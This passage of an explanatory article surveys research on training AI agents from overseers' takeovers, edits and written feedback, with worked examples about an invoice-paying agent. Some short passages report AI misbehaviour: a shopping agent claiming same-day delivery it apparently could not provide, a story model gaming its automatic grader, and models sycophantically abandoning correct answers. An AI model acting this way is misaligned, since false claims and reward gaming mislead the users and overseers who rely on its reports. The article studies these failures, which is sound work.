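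Written notes often combine useful and identifying information. If the clerk writes that Petra in the warehouse reported the damage, the fact that the report came from the warehouse is useful for training, but her name isn't. Replacing "Petra in the warehouse" with "a warehouse worker" keeps that fact, although it may still identify her if only two people work there.

Pausing the recording, as Meta allowed, keeps the whole task out of the data. This protects the employee better than a filter that might miss something, but it also leaves the data with few examples of sensitive work, where an agent's mistakes can do the most harm. For filtered records, developers can ask a reviewer with access to the originals to check a sample. If the reviewer cannot tell from the filtered version why the overseer made the correction, the record is a poor training example.

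## How do edits and takeovers train an agent?

Edits and takeovers show what an overseer would have done in the agent's place, and developers can train the agent to copy those actions. The simplest form of copying, behavioural cloning, uses only recordings of an expert doing the whole task. Because these recordings are off-policy data, one early mistake on a long task can lead the agent into situations they never covered.

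*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The agent that copied it often ran up to an obstacle and got stuck, because the expert had never been in that position. Extra demonstrations did not help, since they contained the same early jumps.

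### Corrections in the situations the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the expert's answers in situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first policy on the recorded actions.
2. That policy attempts the task while software records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those situations.
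4. Developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

In step 2, the expert can also choose some of the actions, a smaller share each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering corrections. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy no longer fell off the track, while behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read words letter by letter and used each prediction to help make the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%, probably because one wrong letter has little effect on the program's next input.

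A data flywheel works much like DAgger, except that DAgger's expert says what to do in every recorded situation, while a clerk corrects only the mistakes she notices.

### How errors add up over a long task

Ross and colleagues compare the two approaches by the cost of a whole run. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ does the task, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the same for the expert. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at a given step. If developers measure $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert reaches, as in behavioural cloning, the guarantee is

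$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

If the policy has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 per step, the bound for behavioural cloning allows $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ extra bad steps per run. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is about 9.5%, and if the first mistake spoils every later step, the average is 4.9 bad steps per run. The bound is about twice that average, but it is the right order of magnitude.

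The other bound is $u \times 100 \times 0.001 = 0.1u$. If an expert could repair any mistake with a total of one bad step, the bound is 0.1 extra bad steps per run. If repairs take up to five bad steps, it is 0.5. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, $u$ is 100 and the advantage disappears. When an invoice agent opens the wrong file, $u$ is small, but if it sends money to a fraudster, the mistake may be impossible to repair.

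DAgger finds a policy of this kind after roughly $uT$ rounds, apart from an added constant that does not grow with $T$. The constant could easily exceed 0.1, so the example illustrates how errors grow with task length but does not predict how many errors an agent will make.

Later theory is kinder to behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses training that minimises $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, as supervised fine-tuning does. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, it proves that

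$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$D_H^2$ measures how much the policy's complete runs differ from the expert's, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Task length does not appear in the bound, although a longer task may require more candidate policies. The two results are compatible because a longer demonstration also contains more examples, which can lower the error rate per step.

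The newer bound holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the expert. Mario's simple controller could not match a planner that simulated the game's future, and an invoice agent can't match a clerk who hears about crushed cartons from a colleague. Corrections in situations the agent itself gets into are still useful then, because they show how to recover from the mistakes it will make as an imperfect copy of the expert.

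### Learning from takeovers

DAgger asks a driver to keep steering even when the policy is controlling the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer worse when the car does not respond as they expect, which spoils the corrections. In their human-gated version, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, returns the car to safety and hands control back. Only the person's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data.

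Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. All methods started from 10,000 recorded expert actions and gained up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. The original DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human was in control less often. On a real car with simulated obstacles, each method drove about a kilometre. Behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to establish much. They also warn that the method does not suit tasks where people cannot spot danger and react quickly, which includes a lot of office work.

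HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did by itself. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keep most of it. Their system, Sirius, sorts recorded actions into four classes and weights each class by the share it should have in training divided by its actual share. With invented shares for the raw data, the weights work out like this:

| Class | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
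|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Human actions during takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The robot's last 15 actions before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| The robot's other actions | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Takeovers get more weight in training because they are rare and happen where the robot needs help. The 15 actions before a takeover get zero weight because they probably include the mistake. They took about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time.

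Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods, over three rounds of use and training. Sirius's success rates were 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than those of the best earlier methods. Performance fell when they removed the special treatment of any class of training data, or when takeovers made up much more or much less than half of it. Only one operator supervised each task, so the best settings may partly reflect that person's reactions and tolerance for risk.

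The operator also had to step in less often as the robot improved. *ARMADA* (2025) reports a larger drop for a system in which several robots share human help. Its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, partly because of how the system rewinds the robot after a failure.

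### When nobody steps in, or somebody steps in late

Sirius treats actions that nobody interrupts as reasonable, though less valuable than a person's. But in *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that training on stretches without a takeover made their real robots worse, probably because the robots acted less well on their own in the real world than in simulation. They left those stretches out and trained half on takeovers and half on the original demonstrations.

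Smith and colleagues also changed the takeover itself by mixing the person's command with the policy's. The person's command gets more weight if the two differ, if the policy is uncertain or if the person pushes hard on the controls. On two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds, policies trained this way succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than policies trained with HG-DAgger. This may be because the corrections stay closer to movements the policy has already learned. Two of the researchers supplied the takeovers for these results, and the gains were smaller with data from 14 novices.

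An overseer can also take over too late for the agent to learn the most useful lesson. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that drifts off its path. If the expert takes over just before the robot hits a tree, it learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Overseers may react late because they are distracted, because small errors take time to become visible, or because they expect a good agent to recover without help. The last reason is a problem for a data flywheel, since overseers may wait longer to correct better agents.

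To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three data sets of equal size. A program played the expert, so they could control the delay. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, and early terminations roughly tripled from short to long delays.

In their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the expert rates how late each takeover came, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent). These ratings make it possible to compare stretches of driving. If an expert who tolerates errors up to level 3 takes over during one stretch, and an expert who tolerates only level 2 lets another stretch pass, the driving in the first stretch must have been worse. From many such comparisons, a model learns to score how bad each action is, much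 as a reward model learns scores from preference pairs. The policy is then trained to copy the expert where the expert acted, and to avoid actions scored as bad everywhere else.

Human experts supervised the policies in three simulated driving tasks:

| Task | Progress with HG-DAgger | Progress with LfDI | Runs ended by a crash or driving error, HG-DAgger | Same, LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 510 units of distance | 928 units | 85% | 34% |
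| Roundabout | 61% completed | 72% completed | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 52% completed | 51% completed | 45% | 40% |

An older method, which treats all driving outside a fixed period before each takeover as good, failed in every highway run. But LfDI depends on honest ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' own ratings with the delays they had asked the experts to aim for, its highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

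Office software could easily collect similar ratings. If a clerk takes over at the tenth invoice because the agent has used the wrong tax code since the third, she could mark the third invoice as the first mistake. Developers would then know that invoices three to nine are bad examples, even though she let them pass.

### Adding the agent's own experience

Even good, timely takeovers leave some faults uncorrected. For example, few people would interrupt a robot for folding a shirt slightly too slowly. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* that a takeover disrupts the task and that even experts vary in how well they correct. Their method for robots, RECAP, therefore combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own successful and failed attempts.

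The robot first practises a task while an expert watches some of the attempts and takes over when necessary. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Developers then train a second model, the value function $V$, to predict from the camera images how well the rest of the attempt will go. Every step costs 1 and a failure costs a large extra amount, so in a successful attempt $V$ is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures whether things went better than predicted over the next $N$ steps:

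$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $o_t$ is the robot's observation at step $t$. Suppose the value function predicts 40 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25. The advantage is $-10 - 25 + 40 = 5$, because the robot is five steps ahead of the first prediction. If the later prediction were 35, the advantage would be −5.

RECAP turns these numbers into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and trains the policy on all the labeled actions. When the robot is deployed, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good progress. The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without copying them. RECAP gives every human correction the positive label, whatever the value function predicts, which is reasonable only if the experts correct well.

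RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version trained only on demonstrations for the task. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. RECAP added both practice and corrections, so how much the corrections contributed is unclear from this comparison.

Developers could apply the same idea to an invoice agent if they knew which payments had turned out to be right. The value function could give a lower score to an agent that opens the same file three times, which wastes time but which a clerk would probably not bother to correct. However, nearly all the evidence on takeovers comes from robots and simulated vehicles, and in office work a correct outcome may take weeks to confirm.

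### Three ways to use an edit

People who oversee software agents more often edit a finished draft than take over halfway. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses how developers can use such edits. Let $x$ be the request with its documents, $y$ the agent's draft and $y'$ the edited version.

Developers can treat the edited version as a target to imitate. Over $n$ records, they choose the policy that maximises

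$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

They can also treat the edit as a preference pair, with $y'$ as the better response and $y$ as the worse. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability of a response under the new policy, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the drafts. Training then maximises the average, over all records, of

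$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y')}{\rho(y)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new policy stays to the old one.

Finally, the size of the edit can serve as a cost, $c_i = \Delta(y_i, y'_i)$, which is zero if the overseer changes nothing. Developers train a model $f$ to predict this cost from the request and the draft. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that minimises

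$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar f(x, y) + \beta \log \rho(y)\right]$$

The bar over $f$ means a cautious prediction, the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the data about equally well. Without this caution, the agent could drift towards unusual drafts whose predicted cost is low only because nobody has edited anything like them.

The clerk's edit to the carton invoice can supply all three kinds of training example. The input should include the crushed cartons, for example as a delivery report, provided the agent will see such reports in future:

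| Use of the edit | Input | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Invoice, purchase order, delivery report | Pay €1,140 |
| Preference pair | The same | Better: pay €1,140; worse: pay €1,200 |
| Cost | The same, with the draft "pay €1,200" | 60, the difference in euros |

Training on the example as a target makes a payment of 1,140 euros more likely. Training on it as a preference pair makes 1,140 more likely relative to 1,200. With $\beta = 1$, $\sigma$ starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.8 once the policy has doubled the probability of 1,140 and halved that of 1,200. The policy could also increase $\sigma$ by making both payments less likely, as long as the probability of 1,200 falls by a larger factor.

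The measured size of an edit depends heavily on how developers measure it. Misra and colleagues count changed words and word fragments, which is sensible for emails but not for payments. Changing a payment from 1,200 euros to 1,199 alters three digits but only one euro, while changing it to 9,200 alters one digit and adds 8,000 euros.

### When each use works

Misra and colleagues' analysis of imitation and preferences assumes that overseers edit towards better responses in a regular way. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that an overseer turns $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, they assume

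$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the best policy would pay 1,140 euros with probability 0.9 and 1,200 with probability 0.1, the clerk must be nine times as likely to change 1,200 to 1,140 as the reverse. Another assumption is that the overseer has at least probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best possible response in one edit.

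Imitation works well if $\gamma$ is high, because the edited versions are at most $1-\gamma$ times as far from the best policy as the drafts were. With $\gamma = 0.8$, at most 20% of the distance remains, but with $\gamma = 0.1$ up to 90% remains, however many edits developers collect from that version of the agent. Further rounds of editing and training can reduce it. If every new version copied the edits perfectly and the overseers kept editing in the same way, at most 35% would remain after ten rounds with $\gamma = 0.1$.

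Preference training does not have this built-in limit, because the edited version only has to be better than the original, not good. But the records have to cover the kinds of response that the new policy might give. Cost-based training does not need the assumption about how people edit, but it does need records that include responses like those of the best policy, and a cost simple enough for a model to learn.

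Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preferences on summaries and emails. They left out the cost-based method because it was hard to implement. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played a user with hidden wishes such as a brief style or a professional greeting. In one set of records this user corrected every departure from its wishes, and in another it corrected only a random selection. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, then measured how much a user who corrected everything still had to change. Lower scores are better:

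| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training a model to imitate full edits almost halved the amount of editing its summaries needed, but training it to imitate partial edits barely helped. Preference training worked better than imitation on partial edits, as the theory predicts. The theory does not explain why preference training did poorly on summaries with full edits. The preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetitions before scoring.

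Combining both objectives worked by far the best for summaries, perhaps because imitation keeps the edited version likely while the preference pair makes the draft less likely. But it did badly on emails with partial edits. The last row of the table shows a program that tries all the trained models on new requests and increasingly uses the one whose output needs the least editing. It did not score best in any of the four settings, but it was always within about 0.08 of the best score. Results were broadly similar with a different simulated user. Real people may be less consistent than either simulated user, and each test covered only 200 requests, repeated three times.

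### A half-repaired payment

Suppose the agent proposes to pay 1,200 euros into a supplier's old bank account, although a letter in the file gives a new one. The clerk lowers the amount to 1,140 euros but doesn't notice the outdated account. The edited payment is better than the draft, but it would still go to the wrong account.

If developers use the edited payment as a target, training makes both the right sum and the wrong account more likely. A preference pair does less damage because both versions contain the old account, so the account's effects largely cancel out and the agent learns about the sum but almost nothing about the account. If developers turn the edit into a penalty, it reflects an error of 60 euros when the real error was the whole payment, so the agent learns that the old account is harmless.

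Other records can make up for the omission if clerks overlook different things on different days. The preferred version then has the right sum in one pair and the new account in another, and preference training can combine them. Misra and colleagues' simulated user varied in what it overlooked because it picked the wishes to enforce at random. But a real clerk whose screen never displays the account number will never correct it. The chance of a complete repair is then zero, which breaks the assumption behind both imitation and preference training, and more edits from the same screen will not help.

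If the log records what the clerk saw, developers can limit the damage by training the agent only on the sum and not on the account number. To correct the account number, they need another source, such as the supplier's complaint that the money never arrived.

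## How can written feedback train an agent?

Developers more often tell a coding agent what is wrong than edit its code by hand. A message such as "you changed the wrong file" contains more information than a refusal because it locates the mistake and suggests that the change itself may have been fine. But it doesn't include a score or the finished work that an edit or a takeover provides.

A score of −1 would lose most of the message's content. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two comments, "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos". Both might receive a score of 0.8, although they call for different changes. Other comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", are hard to score. The paper's method works like RECAP, but with written comments in place of the positive and negative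 labels.

### Rereading an answer with the reply in view

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can often correct its answer after seeing the user's complaint, and they use this ability for self-distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model. Here the same model serves as both student and teacher, but the teacher also sees the user's next message.

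Suppose an overseer asks an agent to raise the late-payment fee for German customers. The agent enters the right fee in the settings file for Austria, and the overseer writes "you changed the wrong file". Training then works as follows:

1. Software stores the request, the agent's answer and the overseer's next message.
2. The model computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, given only the request.
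3. Software adds the overseer's message to the request, with an instruction to use this "future user message" as a guide. The model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again, without writing a new answer.
4. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.
5. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely when the model sees only the request.

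In symbols, the score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $y_i$ the token, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it and $o$ the overseer's message. If the token "Austria" falls from 0.9 to 0.09 on the second reading, its score is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$. If the new fee has a probability of 0.8 both times, its score is zero. Training therefore discourages the choice of file and leaves the fee alone, whereas a reward of −1 for the whole answer would have discouraged both. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' own examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores.

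### Results from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations between people and chatbots, which yielded about 50,000 follow-up messages. The results for two of the models were:

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
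| ArenaHard, hard prompts (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved on every test, though mostly by one to three points. The smaller one gained a lot on AlpacaEval but got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to interpret the follow-up messages. The other two models improved slightly or stayed the same.

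Copying the logged answers can't explain the gains. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on those answers without the users' reactions lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The selection of conversations also mattered. The 14,000 came from a collection that keeps only the roughly 3% of chats with signs of feedback. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7 on AlpacaEval and fell to 13.4 on hard prompts.

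These conversations differ from agent sessions in two ways. They were chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the trained models reread answers written by other, older models. A complaint about a chat answer usually concerns a few paragraphs of text, while an agent may have taken 40 steps before the overseer objects.

The same team also tested whether a model can adapt to one person. A model that learned from a user who liked short, casual answers beat its untrained version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. When the team reversed the user's preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But the user was another language model, which also judged the comparisons, and real people are unlikely to state their preferences so consistently.

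### Hints and comments for agents

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts self-distillation to agents and combines it with an ordinary reward. A judge model reads each reply from the user and rates the agent's previous action +1, 0 or −1. If the reply also contains a usable correction, the judge rewrites it as a short hint, and the agent's model rereads its action with the hint in view. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" produces a score and a hint. Extreme log-ratios can destabilise training, so the method caps their magnitude. The personal-agent tests used a cap of 1, so the −2.3 from the earlier example would count as −1.

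Wang and colleagues simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who shared one agent but preferred different styles. They counted the sessions until the agent met a user's preference three times in a row without a reminder. This took an average of 10.3 sessions with both scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints are more informative than scores but rarer, which is probably why they were slow on their own. When each user had a separate agent, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, about the same as the 15.1 for software that only stores notes about the user.

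Another weakness of rereading is that it can only assess what the agent did. If an agent never opens the delivery report, its trajectory contains no such step to reinforce. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, examined mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model did much better when given useful extra information, but training it by rereading its failed attempts transferred little of this ability. Their method instead finds the faulty stretch, has the model with the extra information rewrite only that stretch, and trains on the new version. The rewritten part starts from a situation the agent actually reached, as in DAgger. On simulated shopping and household tasks, this method beat the best alternatives by 5.6% and 7.5%.

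An agent may even learn more from a comment on its mistake than from the corrected action. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model review the steps of customer-service and shopping agents. For each mistake, the model wrote the right action and an explanation of what was wrong. In training, the agent was shown its mistake, followed by a fixed message that the step was incorrect, and learned to produce the explanation, the right action or both.

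Across four models and two sets of tasks, agents trained only on explanations always outperformed agents trained only on corrected actions, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Much of that average comes from one model's large gain in shopping, and without it the average is 3.1 points. Agents trained on both did 8.4 points better than agents trained in the usual way, on corrected actions with the mistake left out. After training, the agents worked normally, without having to criticise themselves.

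The reviewer had information that the agents lacked, such as the reference solution. Without this information, the trained agents' success rate fell by 7.5 points on average, while removing the detailed reviewing instructions usually mattered less. This suggests that comments from overseers could also be useful, since overseers often know things the agent doesn't. But an overseer may write only a few words about one mistake, while a reviewing model comments on every step and explains every mistake.

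The form of the comment matters too. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a critique that followed the model's own reasoning step by step with a complete reference solution. Self-distillation scored 5.27 points higher with the critique, because it mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning had failed. A note that points to the third invoice may therefore be more useful than a perfect set of payments prepared differently.

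Even a correct comment does not guarantee improvement. In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained models on verified corrections. The models learned to predict such corrections but did not reliably recover from errors. The test had only 20 to 25 questions, most of which the models could already answer, so any benefit would have been hard to detect.

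### Purchases and written directions

A shopping agent can learn from what customers write and from what they buy. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B model in two stages, using logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese site JD.com.

The first stage used reinforcement learning on sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent recommended a ranked list of products, and its reward depended on where the item the customer had bought ranked in that list. For a single item at rank $k$ in the top ten, the reward is $1/\log_2(k+1)$, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. The reward is 0 if the item is missing from the list.

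The second stage used 7,437 follow-up messages and other reactions. A language model sorted them into types, such as a complaint that the agent had ignored a stated requirement, or a new condition that the agent could have guessed. It discarded changes of topic and wrote a short explanation of each remaining reaction. The agent then wrote a new answer to the original request, and the same model scored each token of that answer after being shown the reaction and the explanation.

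Zhang and colleagues tested the results on logged conversations that they had kept out of training. In the table, an objection counts as resolved if a language model judged that the new answer dealt with the customer's reaction:

| Training | Bought item ranked first | Objection resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| None, but the agent revises its own answer | 27.7% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning on good logged answers | 28.7% | 40.6% |
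| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Directions only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then directions | 42.1% | 60.2% |

The agent learned what to recommend from purchases and how to respond to customers from directions. Combining the two signals was useful because the agent learned both, but each did little to improve the other's measure. The difference between 60.1% and 60.2% is one conversation in 812.

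The results are weaker for complaints about ignored requirements, the messages most like "you changed the wrong file". Training on directions alone left the rate of resolved objections unchanged at 52.3%. The full method raised it to 56.9%, a difference of only three of the 65 test cases. About two thirds of the examples were conditions the agent could have guessed, and most of the improvement came from these.

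One of Zhang and colleagues' examples also casts doubt on the judge. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, and the original agent listed sets that would arrive the next day. The trained agent recommended sets from some of the same brands and described them as available for same-day delivery, and the judge marked the problem as resolved. If they were the same products, the agent had learned to say it had met the customer's requirement when it hadn't. A judge that can't look up delivery times will reward such claims.

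### Expert comments for an automatic grader

Comments can also train the program that grades the agent. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks where experts can judge the work well but don't have time to judge all of it. A weaker automatic grader does most of the scoring, and experts comment on a sample to keep the grader accurate.

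Training starts with the automatic grader's scores as the reward. After a while, the model's work may continue to get high scores from the grader while the expert's opinion of it declines. Ye and Benton therefore collect expert comments on recent work, update the grader and resume training, either at regular intervals or when they detect a decline.

They tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and on plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger Claude models played the experts. The upper limit was the result of training with an expert score for every piece of work, which took on the order of 100,000 scores and raised quality by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The other results are shares of that gain:

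| Grader | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated | 8% | 39% |
| Expert comments used to improve its instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert comments and scores | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Better instructions helped the weak story grader but not the plan grader, which was already better without them. Fine-tuning worked for both. For stories, a grader trained on the comments without the expert's scores also recovered about 80%. A grader trained only on the scores did much worse, even though it had as much data as the best one. Within 200 training steps of each update, the story model had learned to raise its scores from this grader without satisfying the expert. The comments seem to give the grader reasons that still apply when the work changes.

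The fine-tuned story grader that used the fewest comments still needed 3,000 commented stories at the start and 1,500 more at each update. At ten comments a day each, one clerk would need 300 working days for the first batch, while 50 clerks could finish it in six. The simulated experts also wrote long assessments, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### When the model misreads the message

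Self-distillation has no separate check on what the overseer meant. Kleine Buening and colleagues say on their project page that the model can recognise whether a message is relevant and how its answer could have been better. If the model can't, training pushes it in the wrong direction.

The message could have the opposite of its intended effect. "You changed the wrong file" is a likely reply to an answer that changed the wrong file, so a model that merely guessed which answer came before this complaint would assign a higher probability to the wrong answer. The instruction to use the message as a guide is meant to prevent this, but a weak model may not follow it reliably.

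Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested more directly whether models can use comments. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve them, without any further training:

| Comment | Qwen3-8B fixed the error | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| "It is wrong" | 59.5% | 89.7% |
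| What is wrong | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

With comments from real chats, the smaller model's success rate rose from 26% to 53% and the larger one's from 70% to 89%. These figures are rough because the automatic judge often disagreed with a human checker on those chats. Still, models can clearly use many comments, and specific ones help most.

The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues may also explain why Liu and colleagues found that answers rewritten with user feedback were often no better than fresh ones. The study used real chats in which only the answer written with the user's comment fixed the problem. A strong judge model preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Developers who use such a judge to choose training examples could discard corrections that the model could not have made alone.

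The overseer's feedback may be wrong, for example because they misread a file name. Language models often abandon a correct answer when someone objects, even if the person gives no reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that how much a model may write before answering again affects how often it abandons correct answers relative to how often it fixes wrong ones. In self-distillation, the model writes nothing new before it rescores its answer, so it may be especially likely to give in.

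Teaching the model to resist every objection would not help either. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give in to objections without evidence can make it worse at correcting a wrong answer when it gets new evidence. It is safer for developers to check the objection against the record where possible. For example, if the request named the file that the agent changed, they can leave the objection out of the training data.

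Self-distillation may depend less on the content of the extra text than one would expect. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) gave the teacher either a correct or an incorrect worked solution. The incorrect solution changed the student about as strongly as the correct one, and in nearly the same direction. The solutions were for reasoning problems, but if the same holds for user complaints, part of the gain on chat benchmarks might come from rereading with any plausible text in view. Developers could test this by shuffling the messages between conversations before training.

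Written feedback sometimes reflects a change in what the user wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe was a good answer to the first request, but a model trained on the second message without a filter becomes more likely to give vegan recipes to everyone. In their sample of real chats, an automatic filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to all users who ask the same question.

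The clerk's note about the crushed cartons raises a similar problem, because 1,200 euros was correct given the agent's files. Developers can add the delivery report to the input, as with her edit, but here both readings must include it. A model that already deducts damaged goods when the input includes a report will then give 1,200 euros a low probability in both readings, so the score stays near zero.

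If a user asks for an email and then sends an unrelated message such as "What is 27*4?", that message should not affect how the model writes emails. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, the scores after such messages were close to zero and occasionally slightly positive, so a change of subject can count as weak approval even if the user has given up on the answer.

A relevant reply can also concern an earlier answer, which users sometimes want to revise, as Liu and colleagues point out. As with an interruption, the cause of an objection may be many steps back. If an agent changed the wrong file at step 5 and the overseer objects only after an accurate summary at step 40, rereading only the summary may discourage the agent from reporting its mistake honestly.

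## What happens when approval becomes the reward?

Most overseers write little and only accept or reject what an agent offers. Developers can use these reactions directly as rewards. The coding company Cursor has described in detail how it did this, first for code completion and then for an agent. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it. The product became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

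### When a suggestion is worth showing

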